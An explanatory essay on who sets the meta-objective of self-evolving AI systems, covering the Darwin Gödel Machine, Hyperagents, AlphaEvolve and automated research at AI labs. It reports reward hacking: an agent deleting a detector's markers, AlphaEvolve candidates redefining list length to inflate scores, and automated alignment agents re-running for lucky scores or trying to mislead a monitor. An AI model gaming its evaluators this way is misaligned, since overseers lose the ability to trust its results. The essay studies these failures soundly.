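# Who designs the meta-objective of a self-evolving AI system, and what goes wrong when it is badly designed

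## What a meta-objective is and how selection uses it

A self-evolving AI system uses feedback to make repeated, lasting changes to its own parts without a person approving each step. These parts may be program code, stored memory, tools, or weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). Many recent systems are agents built around a large language model. The model produces text and decisions, and a surrounding program called the scaffold gives it instructions, runs its commands, and stores what it will need later.

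Many changes to a working program do nothing or break it, so a self-evolving system needs a criterion, called the meta-objective, for which changed versions to keep, copy or discard. Unlike an ordinary objective, which is used to evaluate an answer or an action, a meta-objective is used to evaluate the version of the system that produced it. The meta-objective can differ from the intended goal, which is what the people behind the system want from it, whether or not any score captures that. The difference can grow when the system runs for many rounds without human approval.

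### Which systems count

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) set three conditions that a system must meet to count as self-evolving. Some signal must steer its changes towards better performance, whether a numerical reward, a written critique or an outcome in the environment. The changes must outlast the session. The loop must also run without human approval of each step, though people may set safety limits and the range of permitted changes beforehand. An agent that appends every conversation to a memory store fails the first condition because nothing steers what it accumulates. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, fails the third because people ran the tuning. Voyager, an agent that writes reusable skill functions and keeps them in a library, meets all three.

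Every language-model agent adapts in some sense while it works, but not all of these changes persist. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's configuration (its weights and scaffold) from its temporary working state, such as an intermediate plan or short-term memory. An agent that notices a mistake halfway through a task and revises its plan has changed only its working state, and the revision disappears when the task ends. The paper defines self-improvement as a durable change to the configuration, caused by the agent's own activity.

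Definitions differ most on autonomy. Lin and colleagues want the agent itself to decide when and what to change. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, ask for self-initiated exploration or learning, but they treat full autonomy as an aspiration and do not exclude early systems that fall short of it. The looser reading requires only that no person approves each step, so it covers more of the systems researchers have built, including the example below.

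### Once round the loop

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. According to Ren and colleagues, the proof also had to account for every later self-modification. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) regard such proofs as impossible in practice and replace them with tests. Their system changes itself, tests the result on a benchmark, and makes further changes from there.

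A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one coding agent, a Python program built around a frozen language model (one whose weights stay fixed). The agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It may edit its own Python code, but not the model's weights or the separate code that stores agents and picks which one to modify. The line between what a system may change in itself and what stays fixed is called its editable boundary.

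A round goes as follows.

1. **Propose a change.** The outer program picks a parent from the stored agents. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's log from a task it failed, chooses one improvement that should help on any repository, and writes it up like a bug report. The parent then implements that improvement in a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
2. **Evaluate.** The child attempts coding tasks, and automated tests decide which ones it solved. An evaluator is whatever produces the score (a test, program, person or model), so here it is a benchmark with its tests.
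3. **Keep or discard.** If the child compiles and can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive, the store of earlier versions from which new ones may still descend. Otherwise the program throws it away.
4. **Repeat.** The next parent can be any agent in the archive whose score is short of perfect, including the very first.

In the first step, o1 also receives the hidden tests for the failed task to help it diagnose the failure, so its proposal could in principle include the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and report no sign of this.

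Evaluation is expensive, so it runs in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repository tasks that human reviewers judged solvable, every child first gets 10 tasks. Children that show they can edit code get 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the stages are 10 tasks and then 50.

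After 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agents could view files by line range, replace a single string instead of overwriting a whole file, and make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose among them. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. In a comparison run, the original agent did all the modifying, so that no improvement fed back into the improver, and the best score was 39.0%, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 in the self-referential run.

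These scores are now out of date. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and o3-mini, from January 2025, and even then closed commercial systems did better on SWE-bench. The mechanism and two details of the results are still useful. Only 51.3% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code, so the keep-or-discard test removed about half of what the loop produced. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a loop that discarded every child worse than its parent would have cut off the line that led to the best agent.

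### What the meta-objective is not

Gao and colleagues put the general case in symbols. An agent system Π meets a task, leaves a record of its actions τ and receives feedback r, and an updating strategy f turns the old system into a new one:

Π(j+1) = f( Π(j), τ(j), r(j) )

The designer looks for the f that maximizes the sum of U(Π(j), T(j)) over all tasks T, where the utility function U scores each system on each task. U may combine accuracy with completion time, robustness or any other measure. The formula takes U as given and does not specify who supplies it. The sum counts every version along the way, so a temporary drop in utility lowers the total. In the DGM, Zhang and colleagues report the best agent in the archive, so a temporary drop only uses up computing time.

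The meta-objective in the DGM has two parts. The first is a pass-or-fail test of whether the agent can still edit code. The second is a benchmark score, which affects how often the agent becomes a parent and determines which agent counts as the result.

Zhang and colleagues' intended goal is an agent that is better at coding and therefore better at improving itself. A key assumption, they say, is that benchmark scores reflect those abilities. Some of their evidence supports it. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, though Polyglot was not used in its search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped in, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to other models. It scored 33.3% against the starting agent's 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with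 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results too as improvement that generalises, but gains of about one point are weak support for that when the same agent gained more than sixteen points with the model used in the search.

**The reward inside a training run.** When a company trains a language model by reinforcement learning, it uses a reward to adjust the model's weights repeatedly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, the reward is based on people's preferences between answers. A meta-objective is used to judge the finished version. The two are clearly separate in the DGM, because its models were already trained on rewards that other people had chosen, and the loop doesn't change their weights. In systems that retrain their own weights, both operate in the same loop, and the inner reward can differ from the fitness measure that determines which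 versions survive.

**The parent-selection rule.** This rule picks which stored version the system modifies next. The DGM gives each eligible agent a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Take an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has one working child: its weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the rule picks the weaker agent slightly more often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about level with a childless agent that solves 20%. An agent with a perfect score would get no further children at all. Nobody wants few children from the finished product. The second factor is there to spread the search.

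The selection rule matters even when the scoring stays the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the same benchmark but ran a greedy variant that always modified the best scorer. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% under the standard rule.

Training rewards behaviour, and different internal goals can produce the same behaviour on the training examples. Writers on AI safety use the term mesa-objective for the goal a trained model actually pursues, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. If the model inside the DGM had a mesa-objective, every agent in the archive would inherit it, since they all run on the same frozen weights. The benchmark could not distinguish a model that aims at correct code from one that aims at passing tests, as long as both pass. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents they generated, which is reassuring about how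 the agents behave on coding tasks in a sandbox but does not show what goals the model has.

All of these can give different results for the same pair of agents. Suppose the 50% agent relies on tangled retry code and the 40% agent has a clean new editing tool. The benchmark ranks the 50% agent higher, but the parent-selection rule slightly favours the 40% agent. Someone who wants a maintainable tool might strongly prefer the 40% agent. The reward used to train the underlying model did not depend on either agent, and whatever goal that model acquired is the same in both.

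### How fast selection works

Scores change a population only through a rule that uses them to decide which members are copied. The arithmetic is clearest in genetic algorithms, programs that breed a population of candidate solutions over many generations. One common rule is the tournament, which draws a few members at random and copies the best of them. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes it as the standard choice in evolutionary computation and notes that larger tournaments select more strongly. The other classic rule is proportional copying, where a member's chance of reproducing is its score divided by the sum of all members' scores.

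*A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) calculates how quickly the best variant spreads under each selection scheme. A tournament of two selects another variant only if neither draw picks the top one. If Q is the share of the population that is not the top variant, this happens with probability Q × Q, so each generation squares Q. If the top variant starts at 1% of the population, Q starts at 0.99, and after nine generations it is 0.99 to the power 512, or about 0.006. The top variant then holds about 99.4% of the population, regardless of how large its lead is.

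Under proportional copying, the top variant's relative lead in score determines how fast it spreads. If it scores 10% more than the rest, the ratio of its share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 96 generations (ln 9,801 / ln 1.1).

| Generation | Top variant's share, best of two copied | Top variant's share, copying proportional to score, 10% lead |
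| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 72.4% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 2.3% |
| 48 | over 99.9% | 49.5% |
| 96 | over 99.9% | 99.0% |

With a 1% lead, proportional copying takes about 924 generations, while the tournament still takes nine. Proportional copying also depends on where the scale starts. Scores of 11 and 10 give a 10% lead, but adding 100 points to every score changes them to 111 and 110, and proportional copying then takes more than a thousand generations. The tournament uses only the order of the scores, so the extra points don't affect it.

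Both calculations assume that there are no new mutations and no noise. The first assumption is false for a self-evolving system, where a better variant may appear during one takeover and start another. The first of two kinds of noise is chance in the copying. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study how finite populations drift at random and can become uniform even when all their members score the same. Chance can also eliminate a new variant that scores best. If there is one top variant among 100 members, and both tournament entrants are drawn from the full population each time, it has about a 13% chance of entering no tournament in the first generation and vanishing. Under proportional copying with a 10% lead, it vanishes about a third of the time.

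The second kind of noise is in the score itself. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will typically score six or seven percentage points above or below 50% on a sample of 60. A tournament copies the higher scorer however small the difference, so it copies lucky agents as readily as good ones. The DGM's Polyglot results may reflect some of this noise. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

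The DGM never removes agents from its archive, and a higher score only raises an agent's odds of becoming a parent, so it follows neither textbook rule. If two agents have the same number of children, one scoring 50% is about a third more likely to be picked than one scoring 45%.

### Proxies and the ways they fail

The benchmark score in the DGM is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. The arithmetic above applies to anything that raises this score, so a leading variant takes over in the same nine generations whether it leads because it writes better code or because it exploits a flaw in the tests.

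The general risk is Goodhart's law, which Zhang and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward hacking is a severe form of this problem, in which the system raises its score without achieving the intended goal. Zhang and colleagues call it objective hacking and observed it in a side experiment, where an agent defeated a detector of made-up tool use by deleting the markers the detector relied on. If the evaluator changes over time, people also need an anchor, which is a fixed set of human labels or objective results to check the evaluator against. The DGM has no such anchor because its benchmarks don't change during a run.

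Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, without one final target. The DGM's archive comes from that tradition, but the system still scores every agent on one fixed benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve as well, "as in true open-ended processes."

A population can also fail by becoming too uniform. Behavioural diversity is how differently its members act, not how differently their code reads. Two agents may share almost no code and still solve the same tasks by the same steps. The factor 1 / (1 + n), called the "novelty bonus" in the DGM's paper, counts working children and does not compare behaviour. It keeps the search from concentrating on one parent, and the archive keeps old branches available (without an archive, the SWE-bench run got no further than 23.0%). Neither would stop the archive from filling with agents that behave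 alike despite having different code.

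## Who writes the objective in published self-improving systems

More than one group wrote the DGM's meta-objective. Its researchers wrote the rule that a child must still be able to edit code, while other people had written the benchmark's tests for their own purposes. Most published systems divide the work similarly. The objective can come from researchers who write a scoring program, the makers of a public benchmark, people who give ratings, a model that acts as judge, the system itself, or an environment in which versions only survive or fail. Two of the systems below, AlphaEvolve and SAGA, improve programs or molecules rather than their own code, but the question of who sets the objective also applies to them.

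### Six possible authors

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps the rewrites that score best on a grade its researchers designed. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, give every version *a* the same tasks and the same budget in dollars, and compute

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r_priv(x_t)

where T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution the agent hands in for task t, and r_priv is its score on data the agent never sees. While it works, the agent sees only a separate public score. The researchers chose the tasks, the budgets, the hidden data and the rule that the highest g wins. They left the agent to choose which of its draft solutions to develop and which to hand in, and the loop rewrote that inner selection rule repeatedly. In an eight-day run the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which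 raised g from 0.703 to 0.778.

Polyglot, the coding benchmark from the DGM experiments, shows how much a benchmark's makers leave for its users to decide. Paul Gauthier published it in December 2024 with a leaderboard, on which a model gets a second attempt after seeing the test results. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to steer a successor to the DGM. As in the DGM experiments, agents got one attempt at each task and were tested on 10 tasks, then 50 more. An agent that solves four or fewer of the first 10 is counted as failing the other 50. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent able to solve half of them would fall short 38% of the time and score at most 4 out of 60. The benchmark's tests determine what counts as a solution, but the researchers who borrowed them set this cutoff, which can decide an agent's future.

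The same experiments use people's ratings indirectly. In one task the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it, and its score is the share of real decisions it matches. The conference reviewers were deciding what to publish. Zhang and colleagues made agreement with those decisions the objective, and they warn that the system may amplify any bias in them. Ratings that people give while a system evolves are less common. In *Agentic Evolution*, a survey of roughly 300 papers, the Sico Team describes human-involved selection as rare and low in bandwidth. The team found that fully autonomous evolution had the strongest results where a deterministic checker, independent of the system, was available.

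Where no such checker exists, a model can act as judge. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a language model builds a reward for an open-ended task and then attacks it with test cases, which it labels blind. Wherever the reward disagrees with a label, the model repairs the reward. The attacks and repairs continue until no disagreement remains or the attack budget runs out. The reward then stays frozen while the agent does the task. The researchers set the budgets and the checks that a repair must pass. The model supplies the labels, so its mistakes can enter the reward through the repairs. The design also has an outer loop to improve how rewards are built, but the experiments cover only the inner loop.

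SAGA proposes new objectives as it works. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, used it to design antibiotics, starting with high potency and low toxicity as objectives and a constraint against copying known molecular structures. One language-model agent analyses the best molecules so far, another proposes objectives, and a third turns these into scoring code. In the fully automatic mode, the first agent found that molecules with high predicted activity tended to be less drug-like, and that many top scorers contained chemical groups the body breaks down easily. The system then added a score for metabolic stability. Scientists still chose the overall goal and the measures for judging the final candidates. In the other two modes, they also comment on the analysis or help choose the objectives.

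An environment can select among systems without anyone having written a score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines selection pressures broadly, as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to their environment's demands. In one comparison run in *Hyperagents*, survival was close to the only criterion, because every version that compiled had an equal chance of being picked as a parent. But the researchers had still written the check for compiling, and the agents could read their own scores while they modified themselves.

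### How mathematicians write and repair a score

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly alter a Python program and build on the alterations that score well. The user supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that scores every candidate. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The research team works at Google DeepMind and was testing its own interface. The study drew on interviews, messages and usage logs, and had no comparison group.

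Most of the mathematicians typed a short description of the problem, and an assistant built on a language model drafted the evaluation function and the rest of the setup. The assistant's prompt included advice from AlphaEvolve's developers on how to frame a problem so that the search makes progress. The user then ran a local test that used little compute, looked at the scores and pictures, and asked for changes. One participant had only just learned that users could edit the code by hand. A person therefore decides whether to accept the function, but often a model has written it, guided by the developers' advice.

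Much of the repair work consists of changing the score so that it rewards partial progress. One participant wanted to cover a set with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in any number of dimensions) as possible. The score counted only whole hyperplanes, so six that nearly worked as five scored the same as any other six. The participant asked for partial scores, with 5.1 meaning six hyperplanes but close to five. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding five hyperplanes that cover almost everything. The participant replied that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case, and the team member then proposed a high penalty for each missing edge. This would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. All of these proposals kept the mathematical goal and changed only the proxy used to score solutions.

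Other repairs close loopholes. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of length for it. Python lets a program define its own list type and specify what the built-in length function returns for it. If an evaluation function uses that length to measure a candidate's answer, the candidate's own code determines the result, and a list of ten points could be counted as a thousand. A ban on editing the evaluation function does not prevent this, because the function is unchanged. The user has to find the loophole and close it, for instance by copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them.

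Before a long run, a critique agent checks the setup for known patterns of reward hacking. The agent is another language model, prompted with the developers' descriptions of hacks they have seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was effective at catching common hacks before the search began. Hacks still emerged often during the search, and one participant said that a run that seemed to be going well had often been cheating. The researchers don't count how many hacks the agent caught or missed, and they concede that the evidence for their support tools is limited. A checker working from a list of past failures is also likely to miss new ones. The mathematicians relied mainly on watching exploratory runs. They looked at what a run produced, fixed the function and started again.

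### What Hyperagents may edit

In the DGM, agents got their instructions on what to improve from a procedure they could not change. *Hyperagents* removes that restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The meta agent starts with a single instruction, to modify any part of the codebase. Versions may change their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, as well as how many calls they make to the language model and how those calls are arranged. The evaluator, task data, underlying model and total number of iterations stay fixed, and normally the parent-selection rule does too.

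| System | Code that does the tasks | Procedure that proposes changes | Parent-selection rule | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM | Editable | Partly editable | Fixed | Fixed |
| AIDE², main run | Editable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| *Hyperagents*, main runs | Editable | Editable | Fixed | Fixed |
| *Hyperagents*, preliminary run | Editable | Editable | Editable | Fixed |

When the meta agent could be edited, the best agents matched a median of 71% of the real decisions on papers held back for testing, compared with 0% when the original meta agent made all the modifications. The gap overstates the gain in judgement, because the starting agent scored zero only for failing to produce answers in the required format.

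Zhang and colleagues say they keep the rest fixed for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming, and to keep runs comparable. Comparability is the most straightforward reason, since a score of 0.7 on one benchmark is hard to compare with 0.6 on another. Keeping the rest fixed only partly prevents gaming, as the redefined length in AlphaEvolve shows, and Zhang and colleagues say that hiding the test tasks does not stop agents from gaming the training score. They also regard this restriction as provisional, writing that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change everything, including how it selects and evaluates parents.

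An appendix reports a preliminary run that moves the boundary outward by one component. The system began by choosing parents at random and could rewrite that rule. Within a few iterations of every run, it had replaced random choice with a version of a standard formula known as upper confidence bound:

priority = score + c × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

Here n is the number of children an agent already has, N is the total number of children, and c sets how much exploration counts. With c = 0.3 and N = 20, an agent that scores 0.6 and has eight children gets a priority of about 0.77, while a childless agent that scores 0.4 gets about 0.92, so the weaker agent goes first. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and several raised c when progress stalled.

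Average test performance on paper review and a robotics task started at 0.030. It rose to 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the self-modified rule and 0.532 with the researchers' handcrafted rule. Each method had only five runs, and the differences are not statistically significant. The results show that the system can write a sensible selection rule, but they provide no evidence that it can write a better one than people can.

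The researchers also had to decide when a new selection rule takes effect. In their pseudocode, the agent most recently added to the archive picks the next parents, so a new rule takes effect as soon as an agent containing it compiles, even if that agent scores badly.

### The regress argument

Zhang and colleagues motivate their design with a regress. A fixed meta agent limits how far a system can improve, and a further agent placed above it would have the same limitation, and so on without end. They escape by letting the meta agent rewrite itself. A similar regress applies to objectives, and self-reference does not dissolve it so easily:

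1. A system that can change its objective does not adopt every possible change. Some criterion settles which changes take effect, even if it is as crude as "use the newest version's rule".
2. Either that criterion was in place from the start, or an earlier change introduced it. In the latter case, an earlier criterion let that change through.
3. Every run has a beginning, so the chain leads back to a criterion that no change within the run produced.
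4. That first criterion has an author.

If this is right, letting a system write its own objective moves human design to a higher level without removing it.

Published self-improving systems can generate their own training rewards, but they are still judged on tasks they did not choose. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), one model proposes reward functions for training another. The first model is also trained, and its reward is how well the second then performs on a validation set. The researchers no longer write the second model's reward function, but they choose the validation tasks and how to score them. *AgentEvolver* (2025) describes an agent that invents its own practice tasks and rewards in an environment that provides no objectives. The design still assumes that the agent must eventually master a set of target tasks unknown to it.

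Research is nonetheless moving towards leaving fewer decisions to people. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, divides the field into three stages as systems shed human-engineered constraints. Agents first adapt to one another, then to tasks and feedback that change with them, and finally the mechanism of evolution may itself evolve. According to another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), most systems still evolve one component and freeze the rest, though the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with its agents. Such a system has more levels between the first criterion and the result, but someone still wrote the rule for how the evaluators may change.

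The premise about authorship is the weakest, because it can fail if "author" means a person who chose the criterion on purpose. Competition among agents from different companies, for example, may favour traits that nobody deliberately selected. Even an author who chose the criterion may not have understood it. A researcher who sets a threshold at 40% to save computing time may not think of it as part of the objective. The argument establishes that there is always a first criterion and that it comes from outside the run, but not that anyone designed it with care, which has to be checked case by case.

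### The Gödel machine's utility function

A harder test is a system that may rewrite its own objective. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts almost no part of the software off limits. The machine starts with a program that contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and a utility function u. A typical u is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

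u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step. Before any rewrite, the machine must prove that

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program)

A machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching, so the right-hand side already allows for better rewrites that it might find later. If the axioms are consistent, adopting a rewrite that passes is better than waiting for another.

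The machine may also replace its utility function u, but only if the new function is provably better according to u. Suppose u counts reward over a hundred years and a proposed replacement counts only the next hour. The proof has to compare the hundred-year reward the machine would collect under each function, even though the swap might look excellent by the replacement's own standard. If that reward is 80 units with the replacement and 100 without, no valid proof exists and u stays. A replacement could pass if it were quicker to compute and led to choices at least as good by the old standard.

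Schmidhuber says the Gödel machine needs only one meta-level, not a hierarchy of improvers, because each proof about a rewrite also covers later rewrites. Every rewrite is ultimately judged by the original utility function u, which a person put into the initial program. One of his sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. The machine has no way to judge whether 3 is the wrong number or whether those bits are a poor sign of what the person wanted. He also describes environments in which endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, which counts as an improvement under u.

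A relaxed version replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as". Rewrites that leave the value of u the same can then pass, so anything u does not measure can change without benefit. Systems that test rewrites instead of proving that they help offer even weaker guarantees. In the DGM, a benchmark score describes the version tested and guarantees nothing about its descendants.

### Whether a remote criterion still determines the outcome

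The regress argument may be correct but matter little in practice. A person who fixes only the topmost criterion, while the system works out everything below it, may be an author in name only. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) takes this worry further, predicting that the AI systems least constrained by their original programmers will improve fastest and drift furthest, until the designers' intentions become irrelevant. The paper bases this prediction on an argument about many competing designs over many generations, not on results from a running system.

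Experiments with a fixed criterion show that it leaves much undecided. In notes that one hyperagent stored about its own paper-review results, generation 55 matched 63% of the real decisions and accepted 25% of the papers. Generation 64 matched 61% and accepted 53%. The criterion scores these two reviewers almost equally, though any conference would notice the difference in acceptance rates. Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, after which the meta agent rewrote the prompt to make rejection the default in borderline cases. The criterion pushed the system away from an extreme acceptance rate but did not determine which moderate rate it should settle on.

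Results also vary between runs of the same protocol. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two further runs. On a separate set of tasks, its final agent hacked rewards less often than the starting agent. Srikanth and colleagues welcomed this result, though they had not made it part of the grade.

In SAGA, the scientists did not write the intermediate scores that led to the system's antibiotic candidates, but they used laboratory tests to decide which ones were worth pursuing. Du and colleagues synthesised the top 28 candidates and tested them on *E. coli*. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at the test dose when combined with a compound that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane. Only one of those four did little harm to human cells at its effective concentration, even though low predicted toxicity had been an objective from the start.

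The objection is therefore right that a fixed, remote criterion does not determine the outcome. But the criterion still matters, because versions that fail it are eliminated. Its author keeps less control the more the passing versions can differ from one another. The prediction of runaway drift applies best where no one controls what survives, as in open competition, and less well to a laboratory loop with a fixed grading criterion.

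Working with the system may also change the people who set its criterion. In *Agentic Evolution*, the Sico Team concludes from nearly 100 studies in cognitive science, education and labour economics that working with AI without built-in support can weaken people's ability to evaluate independently, often without their noticing. The effect depends on the task and the design of the interaction, and the studies were not about people supervising self-evolving systems. But the AlphaEvolve mathematicians already used AI-written summaries to decide which candidate programs to examine more closely, and what they saw influenced how they rewrote the score.

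## Who sets the direction when AI companies automate their own research

An AI company whose models do much of its research is partly a self-evolving system. Its models write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, and what works goes into the next model, which then does more of the research. People at these companies still choose the projects and decide which models to release, whereas a new DGM agent joins the archive without human approval. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much those people really decide, because most of the evidence comes from the companies.

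### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

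OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the claim about priorities but is weak evidence for it, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. The figures on human intervention are more informative. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

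Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fourth of five levels above zero on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. At that level, the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the fifth level, it would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement, but Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached that level. The 26% therefore measures how much work people hand over, and gives little information about who picks the goals.

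Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company lists AI evaluation of AI-generated work as a risk, along with the lack of a standard method. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only a rating error, but the exact level is less reliable.

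Models may also be taking over smaller research choices. gentic.news, summarising figures that Anthropic published in June, reports that the best model's choice of next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It also lists choosing which problems matter as something people still do better. But a project's direction also depends on many small steps, so people can still formally choose the project while models increasingly determine where it goes.

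People also see very little of what the agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and it blocked over 21,000 decisions that month, about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

Anthropic came closest to showing its priorities when it disclosed how it used its computing power. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* adds that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so these figures are conservative estimates of safety's share. They show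 how the company divided its computing power that week, but not how it decided which results to keep.

### The automated alignment researchers

One Anthropic project publishes its criterion in detail. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train misbehaviour out of small open-weight models. The researchers picked ten widely studied failures that could plausibly occur in a deployed model, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they chose three to five benchmarks to guide the search and kept another hidden from the agents.

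The researchers also wrote the formula that combines the benchmarks. For each one, they computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.70 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, or the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks scores 0.40, the same as one that closes 40% on each. A plain average would give the first method 0.57. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. The researchers also reject any method that significantly lowers the model's results on school mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction following.

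Within these limits the agents could decide a lot. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code, built the data and read each other's results on a shared forum. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data.

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. On each of the seven, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

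A second comparison tested who should pick the starting idea. The agents began from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. Both groups had some human guidance, though, because they had read the same survey of published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from earlier literature. The experiment suggests that the choice of starting idea matters little once someone has set the target and the score. It didn't test whether agents could have chosen the ten failures themselves.

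To guard against gaming, a monitor compared each method's code before training with a short paper that the agent had to write in advance, and the evaluator scored only approved methods. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmark's data. Afterwards, another monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten imitated a benchmark's format in the training data and eight tried to mislead the reviewer; some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

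This record is reassuring, but Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final review of flagged attempts, so all three probably share any blind spots the model has. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection and that more reward-seeking agents might tamper with the scoring.

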